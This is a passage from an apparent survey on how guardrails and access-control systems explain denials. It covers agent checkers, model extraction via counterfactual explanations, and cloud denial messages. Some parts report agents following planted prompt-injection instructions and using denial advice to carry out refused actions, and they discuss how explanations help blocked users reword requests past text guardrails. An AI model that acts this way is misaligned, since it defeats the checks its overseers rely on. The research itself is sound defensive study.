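A user trying to fix an overbroad guardrail can also make it too narrow, for example by replacing the list of block rules instead of adding to it, which discards the built-in rules. Claude Code has a command that uses a model to review custom rules and flag ambiguous ones. This review is weaker than the change-impact analysis available for firewalls, because no solver can work out every decision that a sentence of English will alter. Replaying recorded actions under the old and new rules, as Yang and colleagues did,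 is a workable substitute.

### Agents that receive a reason

Anthropic's posts on auto mode do not compare agents that receive a reason for the block with agents that receive only a denial, but other researchers have made similar comparisons with their own checkers.

Some of these checkers use formal rules and can return the rule that the action violated. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that returns the part of the command that failed, the test it failed and that test's code. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent that tries to email sensitive data receives a message that untrusted input influenced the action and a suggestion not to email outside addresses. Such reasons are more trustworthy than a language model's because the program that made the decision also produced them.

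*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that returns every rule an action failed, along with a hint. In the paper's example, an agent in an online shop follows a planted instruction and tries to charge a gift card. LeanGuard blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed it and because the card is not on the account. As in the housing case, learning only one of these reasons would not be enough. Sankar and colleagues compared the full message with a bare denial, using five Qwen models on customer service tasks.

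*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on project rules such as running the tests before committing a change. It replayed 190 recorded pieces of work, 114 of which broke a rule, and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. One version of the checker explained each block, and the other returned a generic denial. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reran 70 cases in which an attacker had planted instructions, and gave the agent an explanation, a generic denial or no message. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared agents that received a guard model's full analysis with agents that received only its safety rating.

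| Study | Outcome | With explanation | Bare denial or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Agent complied after its violation was detected | 97.7% | 31.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | Agent completed the user's task after a denial | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Agent met the missing requirement and carried out the denied action | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| *ToolSafe* | Planted attack succeeded (lower is better) | 7.0% | 26.0% |

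The fuller message did better in all four results, but none isolates the effect of giving the reason. Zheng and colleagues' messages could include an instruction, such as to run the tests first, and Sankar and colleagues added a hint to the violated rules. Ma and colleagues' feedback can also specify the next step. The analysis in *ToolSafe* covers the session's history, the request's harmfulness and any link to an attack. An experiment to isolate that effect would need a third group that received the reason without advice, and ideally a fourth that received only the advice.

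The results also differ in strength. Ma and colleagues' 32.5 percent is 13 of only 40 runs, so the gap could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in recoveries, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. But overall task success rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be due to chance. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the gap is very large, but the language model that judged compliance had access to the message the agent had received.

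Zheng and colleagues also found that, of the 76 pieces of work that broke no rule, their checker wrongly stopped 18 when it gave explanations and only 1 when it didn't. They attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad, but that doesn't explain why the checker wrongly stopped so few without explanations. Perhaps a plausible reason leads an agent to give up on a permitted action it would otherwise have continued. If so, explanations make agents more likely to comply with mistaken blocks as well as correct ones.

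*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that denials that include advice on how to continue can lead agents to carry out what the system refused.

Withholding all explanation has drawbacks too, though it is unclear how large they are. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents under strict security settings, which the agents saw only as ordinary system errors. Every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and costs rose by 16 to 167 percent. But no group received explanations, and the settings made 7 of the 89 tasks impossible, so the study can't show how much an explanation would have helped.

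A checker with formal rules could also compute an action that it would allow. Sankar and colleagues describe an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. If the agent proposes to spend another 70, the checker can suggest 40 instead, with a proof that the rules permit it. They call this "repair", though in the terms used for the payroll gate it is recourse. Their search found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 denials that depended on such values, typically in two milliseconds.

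Sankar and colleagues ran this search only after the sessions had ended, so the agents never received the alternatives. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same alternative anyway. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. That suggests the alternatives were useful, but agents that found one may have been doing better in general.

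## How counterfactual explanations expose a decision rule

If a checker responds to a request to spend 70 units by suggesting 40, it also reveals how much of the budget is left. With only yes-or-no answers, an agent might need seven more tries to find that limit in whole units. A counterfactual explanation can reveal far more than one limit. Budgets are rarely secret, but many organizations hide their decision rules because competitors could copy them or people who know a rule can arrange to pass it.

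### One explanation for a loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features, *a* and *b*, such as income and savings in suitable units. Its secret rule is to approve a loan if 3*a* + 4*b* ≥ 25. An applicant at (1, 2) scores 3 + 8 = 11, which is 14 too low. The bank denies her the loan and tells her the closest point, by straight-line distance, at which it would have approved it.

To find that point, let *u* and *v* be the increases in *a* and *b*. Approval requires 3*u* + 4*v* ≥ 14. For a step of a given length, 3*u* + 4*v* is largest when the step points in the direction (3, 4). The step (3, 4) itself has length 5 and adds 9 + 16 = 25 to the score, so the applicant needs 14/25 = 0.56 of it:

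(1, 2) + 0.56 × (3, 4) = (2.68, 4.24)

The new point scores 8.04 + 16.96 = 25, exactly the threshold. The applicant doesn't know the weights or the threshold. If she knows that the rule is linear (a weighted sum compared with a threshold), she can work backward:

1. She subtracts her own position from the new point and gets (1.68, 2.24). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights of a linear rule point in that same direction. The bank's weights must therefore be in the ratio 1.68 to 2.24, or 3 to 4.
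2. The new point lies on the boundary, since otherwise a closer point would have done. She uses it to find the threshold: 1.68 × 2.68 + 2.24 × 4.24 = 14.
3. Her rule is 1.68*a* + 2.24*b* ≥ 14. Dividing by 0.56 gives 3*a* + 4*b* ≥ 25.

She can now predict the bank's decision on every applicant. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such explanation is enough for any number of features. The result also covers logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It assumes that features can take any value and that the explanation is exact, but small errors in the explanation do little to hide the rule. If the bank rounded the point up to (2.7, 4.3), she would get roughly 3*a* + 4.06*b* ≥ 25.6.

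### Learning the rule without an explanation

The applicant could also learn the rule from approvals and denials alone. She holds *b* at 2 and tries values of *a* between 1 and 11, halving the interval after each answer. Ten answers locate the point where the decision changes (*a* = 5.67) to within 0.01. Ten more, with *a* held at 1, locate *b* = 5.5, and the two points determine the line. These 20 answers give a close approximation of the rule, while one explanation gives the exact rule. With 20 features, she would need about 200 answers, but still only one explanation.

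A linear rule is therefore hard to keep secret even from someone who receives no explanations. People who pool their results can also predict decisions on points that nobody has tried. For example, if a bank using a linear rule denies (3, 3) and approves (4, 4), it must also deny (2, 2).

Explanations make the most difference when each attempt can hurt the person making it. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, note that each credit card application can lower a person's credit score. They add that applicants could honestly use a copy of the rule to estimate their chances before handing over their data.

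How much one explanation reveals depends on how the bank defines "closest". The table's last column gives the number of explanations that Otto and colleagues' method uses for a rule with *p* features.

| Distance the bank minimizes | Explanation for (1, 2) | What the applicant learns | Explanations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (2.68, 4.24) | The whole rule | 1 |
| Sum of the changes | (1, 5.5) | One boundary point, and that *b* has at least as much weight as *a* | *p* + 1 |
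| Largest single change | (3, 4) | One boundary point, and that neither feature counts against her | *p* + 1 |

The explanation (1, 5.5) is arguably the most useful to the applicant, because she would have to change only one thing, and it reveals much less about the bank's rule than (2.68, 4.24). But a few such explanations together can still reveal the rule. In this two-feature case, two are enough. A second applicant at (3, 2) would be told (3, 4), and the line through (1, 5.5) and (3, 4) is the bank's boundary.

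A safety margin hides only part of the rule. If the bank moved its straight-line explanation half a unit past the boundary, to (2.98, 4.64), the difference from (1, 2) would still be in the ratio 3 to 4. Only the threshold would remain uncertain, and Otto and colleagues show that an applicant who knows the size of the margin can recover the threshold too.

### Copying more complicated models

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its outputs. Researchers usually measure success by agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original make the same decision.

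Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradient explanations, which show how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights. Copying a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels took one query with gradients and 784 without. For a larger network, a copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On two much larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries by only about a factor of ten.

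Counterfactuals also help expose the decision rules of nonlinear models. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) uses them to copy small neural networks that predict income, reoffending and credit default. The copies in the last column were trained on decisions alone.

| Prediction task | Agreement, 100 queries with explanations | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Agreement, decisions only |
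|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 92% | 94% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87% | 91% | 93% | 71% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit default | 97% | 98% | 99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of explanations. The decisions-only copies for income and credit default were right about 76 and 78 percent of the time, which is what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. They seem to have learned almost nothing from thousands of examples, so a better-trained copy would have been a tougher comparison. The attacker also had realistic data to submit. When the queries used randomly generated people instead, the copy agreed with the original model only 84 to 86 percent of the time on the income task after 1,000 queries.

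Aïvodji and colleagues requested counterfactuals for both kinds of decision and treated each one as an ordinary labeled example. This method tends to misplace the copy's boundary if only denied applicants receive explanations, as is usual in lending. The error arises because training usually leaves space between the boundary and the examples, while a counterfactual lies almost on the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta changed the training to account for this. With 400 queries and explanations for denials only, average agreement on four datasets rose from 89–92 percent to 94–99 percent.

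They also proved that the right-angle argument holds for any smooth boundary at the point where the explanation touches it. Each explanation therefore reveals a small flat piece of the boundary, and a copier can assemble the pieces. If the approved region is convex (it has no dents), the expected error after *n* random queries with *d* features shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power −2/(*d* − 1). Halving the error takes twice as many queries with 3 features and about 1,000 times as many with 21.

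Counterfactuals can also expose the stepped boundaries of decision trees, which compare inputs with a series of thresholds. *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, a 2025 paper, presents an attack that reconstructs trees that agree perfectly with the originals, using orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method without counterfactuals. However, the attacker must be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a region of their choice, which few real services would offer.

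### What the explanation itself adds

A successful copy doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible, since the attacker also sees the decisions. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, define marginal leakage as the difference that the explanation makes when everything else stays the same:

marginal leakage = success with decisions and explanations − success with decisions alone

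Measuring how much explanations help an attacker copy a model requires comparing the copy's accuracy with and without them, using the same attacker, background knowledge and number of queries. Many of the studies also changed the attack method, so they can't isolate the effect of the explanations. In one of the cleaner comparisons, adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on small color photographs. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting.

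Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, found a case where explanations leaked almost no additional information. They analyzed an existing attack that used two kinds of information from explanations: a ranking of the most important features and a set of cutoff values for each feature. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, choosing features by the ranking was not systematically better than choosing them at random. The cutoffs raised agreement by up to 41 points, but they were quartiles of the background data, and attackers could compute similar ones from their own data. An improved attack that used no explanations beat the original by 7 points on models with continuous features.

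This result doesn't apply to counterfactuals. Unlike a ranking of which features matter, a counterfactual gives the attacker a point near the boundary, which they would otherwise have to search for. Magara and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the type of model and could see its probabilities, which reduces the need for explanations.

### The same change for the wrongly and the rightly blocked

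Most people need only a version of their own request that passes, not the whole rule. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a formal link between explanations and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

The link between counterfactual explanations and the decision rule is a version of the duality between sufficient reasons and change sets. At the payroll gate, every set of facts that forces a denial, such as {unmanaged device}, must contradict on at least one fact every set that forces an approval, such as {employee, managed device}.

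The altered request combines the approval set that needs the smallest change with the remaining facts from the original request. For the contractor who wants payroll, the set {employee, managed device} gives the counterfactual described earlier. An attacker looking for a way past the gate would compute the same request.

Ignatiev and colleagues showed the link between explanations and adversarial examples on a network that distinguishes the digits 5 and 6. In one image of a 5, they let only a patch of 20 pixels vary. If any one of these pixels was black, the network answered "5", so each black pixel was an explanation for that answer. The network answered "6" only when all 20 were white. That all-white patch was both the only counterexample to those explanations and an adversarial example.

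*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that an adversarial example has to be a case the model gets wrong, while a counterfactual can be one it gets right. If the loan applicant increases her income and savings to (2.68, 4.24), the bank is right to approve her. If she forges documents with the same figures, the bank makes a mistake by approving her. The bank would give her the same explanation in both cases, because it computes the explanation from the rule and the application, neither of which shows whether she is honest.

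### Choosing explanations when people adapt

A lender can plan for people who act on its explanations. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, model this as a game in which the lender first chooses a policy and at most *k* explanations. Each denied applicant then receives one of the explanations and follows it if approval is worth the effort. The limit prevents someone from reconstructing the policy by posing as many different applicants.

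Suppose a lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 70 percent, and a denied applicant has a 55 percent chance. Following one explanation would raise her chance to 72 percent with little effort. Following another would raise it to 85 percent with more effort, but the loan would still be worth it to her. The lender's expected gain is her final chance minus 70 percent, so it prefers to give the second explanation, which yields 15 points rather than 2. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the greater improvement is also likely to serve the applicant in the long run. She might disagree, since she would do more work for the same loan.

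Finding the best set of *k* explanations is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the most valuable explanation achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible gain. The lender can do better by choosing the policy and the explanations together. The resulting policy is deliberately stricter than a plain cutoff. It may deny an applicant with a 75 percent chance of repayment, whom the lender would profit from approving, because the denial will push her toward 85 percent.

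On real lending and credit card data, the methods benefited the lender more than giving no explanations or giving the ones that were easiest to follow. This advantage remained when applicants often saw another person's explanation and could choose between the two. But when only the total number of explanations was limited, the chosen set left out people over 60. Setting a quota for each age group corrected this.

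Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume in their model that a person who acquires a new set of features is as likely to repay as anyone else who has them. They acknowledge that this may not hold, because people can change what the lender measures without changing their ability to repay. To tell improvement from gaming, a lender must know which features cause repayment.

### What carries over to text guardrails

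The loan calculation doesn't work directly on a text classifier. The bank's explanation lies exactly on the boundary, which gives the applicant an equation. A word can't be changed partway from "kill" to "stop", so an edited prompt usually lands beyond the boundary and gives only an inequality. With the toy word scorer described earlier, replacing "kill" with "stop" shows that "kill" has the higher score, but not how much higher or what scores other words have.

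A bare yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information. Naming one word in a 20-word prompt adds at most 4.3 bits, and naming its replacement from a vocabulary of 10,000 words adds at most another 13.3. By this rough calculation, an explained decision carries up to about 19 times as much information as a bare one. But a scorer with 10,000 word weights of 8 bits each contains 80,000 bits, so copying it exactly could require more than 4,000 explanations. One explanation was enough to expose the loan rule because exact decimals can carry any amount of information.

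A real classifier has far more numbers than that, and the effect of a word depends on its context, so each explanation describes only a small part of the boundary. But an approximate copy needs much less information, and counterfactuals are efficient training examples. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses them to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. In its demonstration on artificial two-dimensional data, a model trained on a few examples and their counterfactuals matched the original's boundary better than one trained on twice as many ordinary examples. The method is meant for developers, and the paper doesn't measure how well an outsider could copy a guardrail.

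Copying is also the less pressing concern, because someone whose harmful request was rightly blocked may need only one version that passes. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that making a guardrail's decisions easier to interpret may open new ways to attack it. How much extra an explanation gives away depends on how easily the person could have found a passing version from the filter's decisions alone. The extra is small if they can try as often as they like, and larger if attempts are few or costly.

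Adapting to explanations is also less useful with text guardrails than in lending. A borrower who pays off debt becomes a safer borrower, and the lender can check the debt. A person who rewords a harmful request usually still wants the same thing, but the classifier receives only the new wording. An explanation that suggests different wording can help a wrongly blocked programmer, but it gives a rightly blocked person the same help without making the request any safer.

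## Limiting what a denial message reveals

An organization can reveal less by leaving some conditions out of its denial messages. Suppose the company with the payroll gate wants to keep its device rule secret, because a thief who knew about it would try to steal a managed laptop. The company still wants to give people useful advice about everything else.

Kapadia and Sampemane (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, addressed this problem with a framework called Know, which they believed was the first of its kind. They focused on systems where access depends on conditions that change unpredictably, such as the temperature of a room. People can't easily guess why such a system refused them, but the reason may be confidential or concern someone else. For instance, if visitors can use a meeting room only while the director is away, explaining a refusal reveals where the director is.

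### The cheapest advice the company may give

Know combines a diagram of the access policy, a cost for each change a user might make, and a meta-policy, or rules about how much of the access policy users may learn. The example below applies them to the payroll gate, with invented costs.

The diagram is an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Every route through it asks its questions in the same order, and routes that continue in the same way share their remaining questions. The payroll gate needs only three:

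1. Is the requester a contractor? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Is the resource payroll? If yes, deny. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is the device managed? If yes, allow. If no, deny.

The hour doesn't appear because it never affects the decision.

The next step is to assign each change a penalty. Suppose the company sometimes hires its contractors, so becoming an employee is difficult but possible. Changing role has a penalty of 90, and fetching a managed laptop has a penalty of 10. Changing the resource has an infinite penalty, because the contractor would no longer be asking for payroll.

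If nothing has to be kept secret, the best advice is the route to "allow" with the lowest total weight. An answer that matches the request has a weight of zero, and any other answer has the weight assigned to that change. For the contractor on an unmanaged laptop, that route is to become an employee and use a managed laptop, with a total weight of 100.

The meta-policy now forbids any mention of the device. Every route to "allow" passes through question 3, so the company can't give complete advice. It can say nothing, or it can leave out the device and tell the contractor that only employees may open payroll. That is true, but even as an employee she couldn't open payroll on the same laptop.

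No message that omits her device can be recourse-valid, however it is worded. The same is true whenever all the facts in one goal-fixed reason are secret. A company can therefore compare its rules with its meta-policy to find out in advance which denials it will not be able to explain adequately.

### What silence gives away

Suppose the company explains the contractor rule whenever it applies and otherwise sends only "Access denied". The gate denies five of the eight possible requests.

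| Denied request | Rules that would block it | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor, payroll, managed device | Contractor rule | Contractors cannot open payroll |
| Contractor, payroll, unmanaged device | Both | Contractors cannot open payroll |
| Employee, payroll, unmanaged device | Device rule | Access denied |
| Contractor, wiki, unmanaged device | Device rule | Access denied |
| Employee, wiki, unmanaged device | Device rule | Access denied |

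The bare message appears only when the secret rule is the sole cause of a denial, so anyone who works out this pattern can tell when the rule has blocked them. An employee who receives the message on her own laptop might try again from her desk, succeed, and guess the rule.

Sending the bare message to everyone would deprive the first contractor of a complete and useful explanation, and it wouldn't fully solve the problem. If employees know that the contractor rule is the only published restriction, a denied employee can infer that another rule exists, whatever the message says. Enforcing the unpublished rule gives people some evidence of it, even if the company keeps its content out of the messages.

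### How secrecy affects the advice

*EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) applies the same ideas to attribute-based access control, in which decisions depend on facts about the user, the resource and the environment. It organizes the rules as a tree that tests one fact at each level. When a request fails, it looks outward from the point of failure for a route to "allow", with limits on how far it searches and how many facts it changes.

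The meta-policy has two parts. A visibility setting controls who may learn about a condition, and a change cost estimates how hard each fact is to change. By default, the change cost is 0 to 40 for facts about the surroundings, 50 to 90 for facts about the user, and 80 to 100 for facts about the resource. Any route that includes a hidden condition has an infinite cost, so EXTree never recommends it. This avoids the half-true advice in the payroll example, but more people receive no advice.

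In one of the paper's examples, the policy has three rules:

- Administrators have access.
- Interns with medium clearance have access.
- Managers in human resources (HR) with low clearance have access.

A manager in HR with medium clearance asks for access, and no rule applies. Changing clearance has a penalty of 70 and changing role has a penalty of 80, so the advice with the lowest penalty is to switch to low clearance. If clearance were a hidden condition, EXTree could use only the first rule, and the advice would be to become an administrator. That would work, but the manager would gain far more access than the request required.

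The paper also describes a search that recommends moving this manager from HR to Finance for 50. After that move, none of the three rules would allow the request, which is a good reason to rerun the rules on any advice before sending it.

Chowdary and Sural measured the effect of secrecy by hiding a growing share of the conditions in an artificial policy with 1,000 rules. The average cost covers only denials for which the search found advice.

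| Conditions visible | Denials with advice | Average cost of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 187 |
| 80% | 100% | 203 |
| 70% | 82% | 255 |
| 60% | 59% | 285 |
| 50% | 53% | 301 |
| 40% | 13% | 301 |
| 30% or less | 0% | none |

Hiding a fifth of the conditions did little harm, probably because such a large policy offers many routes to "allow". A small policy can be much more fragile. At the payroll gate, hiding one condition blocks every route. The experiment also counts only how often advice exists, so it doesn't measure what people could infer about the hidden conditions when advice is absent.

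The arrangement of the tree also affects how often the search finds advice. On another artificial policy, it found advice for every denial when the facts that were hardest to change came first, compared with about 82 percent when the tree was built by the usual method for fast decisions. That order puts the easily changed facts near the point of failure, where the search begins. The search took 2.4 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to be practical. But the advice required four changes on average, which is a lot for someone who wants to open a file. On a more realistic healthcare policy, it required between one and two.

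Chowdary and Sural rate Know as unable to handle large policies, but their experiments compare only versions of EXTree, so they didn't test this.

### What cloud providers disclose

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, limits its explanations of denials according to who is asking. Several types of policy can cause a denial. Some apply to one user, while others, called service control policies, limit what whole accounts in an organization may do. According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, the company began naming the type of policy responsible in 2021. An administrator who learned that a service control policy had caused the denial still had to search all of them to find which one.

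On January 21, AWS (2026) announced that its denial messages would also include the policy's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a unique identifier, for five types of policy. The ARN appears only when a policy explicitly forbids the action. If the request failed because no policy allowed it, there is no single policy to identify, as when a firewall's default rule blocks traffic.

Only requesters in the same account or organization as the policy receive the identifier, which doesn't include the policy's contents. A developer who lacks permission to read the policy can pass the identifier to an administrator who has that permission. AWS expects this to speed up troubleshooting but gives no measurements.

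*Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages* (2025) describes a change to S3, AWS's storage service, that lets requesters in the same organization see the policy type and reason for a denial. Previously, only requesters in the same account could see them. S3 began to include policy identifiers on August 13, 2026. The next day, the cloud consultancy Classmethod published *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026), a test of what different requesters receive.

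| Requester | Cause of the denial | Explanation received |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in, same organization | A separately stored policy forbids the action | Policy type and identifier |
| Signed in, same organization | A policy written directly into a role, session or storage container forbids it | Policy type only |
| Signed in, same organization | No policy allows the action | The type of policy that lacks permission |
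| Not signed in | A policy forbids the action | "Access Denied" |

In one of these tests, the same policy blocked two requesters from the same file. The requester inside the organization received the identifier, while the anonymous requester received only "Access Denied".

Even a short denial message can reveal information. When Classmethod sent anonymous requests to a private storage container, S3 returned "Access Denied", but for a name that nobody had used, it returned a message that the container didn't exist. An outsider can therefore find out which names are taken. Identifiers in denial messages can also reveal more than intended, because some include a name chosen by the administrator. One in Classmethod's test ended in "DenyS3GetObjectIdentity", which gives a good idea of what the policy forbids.

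AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* explains that a denial message mentions only one type of policy even if several deny the request, and advises readers to review all the others that apply. Many explanations written by language models have the same gap. The gap is much less harmful in AWS than in public housing, because an administrator can retry within seconds. Since July 2026, administrators have also been able to test the effect of removing a policy before doing so, using a setting that simulates a request as if chosen policies did not exist (Classmethod, *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator*, 2026).

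Google Cloud has a separate tool for administrators, called Policy Troubleshooter. *Troubleshoot IAM permissions* explains that the tool takes a user, a resource and a permission, and reports whether the user has access and which policies affect the result. It analyzes only policies that the person asking may view, and reports the result for other relevant policies as "Unknown". This is better than an incomplete answer that looks complete, because the person knows to ask someone with wider access.

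In the documentation's example, an automated account can't create a database. The full report shows that one role includes the necessary permission but the account doesn't have that role, and that the role it does have lacks the permission. These facts explain the denial well, but they don't determine how to fix it. The role with the permission is "owner", which grants control over nearly everything in the project, so an administrator who gave the account that role would make the mistake that Shen and colleagues saw so often.

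Google Cloud's *Access-related troubleshooters* describes a tool Google also offers, which takes a denial's unique ID and shows why a security perimeter blocked the request. Like AWS's identifier, the ID lets a requester report the problem precisely without understanding the policy.

### Who should hear every reason

The providers give administrators the full explanation and requesters part of it. This makes sense because administrators need to know every rule involved to fix the problem, and they can usually read the rules anyway. Requesters need to know what they can do next, which may just be whom to ask.

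Messages shown to a whole organization reach many people, including any intruder who steals an employee's password. Know can distinguish more finely between users. Kapadia (2005), in *Models for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, proposed that administrators adjust each user's feedback according to the threat the user seems to pose to the policy's secrecy. A new contractor would then get less detail than a long-serving engineer, but an intruder who had stolen the engineer's password would still see the engineer's messages.

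Arunkumar argues that the right amount of detail depends on the kind of decision. Giving every reason for an access-control denial can help an attacker probe the policy. For public benefits, he thinks withholding reasons does more harm than giving them, because the applicant loses time and benefits with each failed reapplication. He concludes that these explanations should give every reason, or at least tell the applicant that there is more than one.

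The argument about benefits is strong. The rules he studied are also published federal regulations, so withholding a reason from an applicant protects no secret. Someone who wants to cheat can look up the asset limit, while an honest family may not know where to find it.

The argument about access control is less general. Many access rules are no secret within a company, and hiding them from staff mainly creates work for administrators. Where a rule does need protection, the company can still choose among several messages. These are the options for the contractor on an unmanaged laptop:

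| Message | Use to the contractor | What it says about the device rule |
|---|---|---|
| Access denied | None | Nothing |
| Contractors cannot open payroll | She may change her role and still be denied | Nothing |
| Contractors cannot open payroll, and another condition also applies | She knows that changing her role is not enough | That another rule exists |
| Contractors cannot open payroll, and this device is unmanaged | She knows everything she would have to change | What the rule requires |

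The third message is a reasonable compromise if the content of the rule is secret but its existence isn't. Adding a reference number would let an administrator look up both reasons and decide whether the contractor should have access. But if nobody answers requests that cite the number, the contractor is left with an incomplete explanation, and the administrator never learns that the gate is blocking an auditor.
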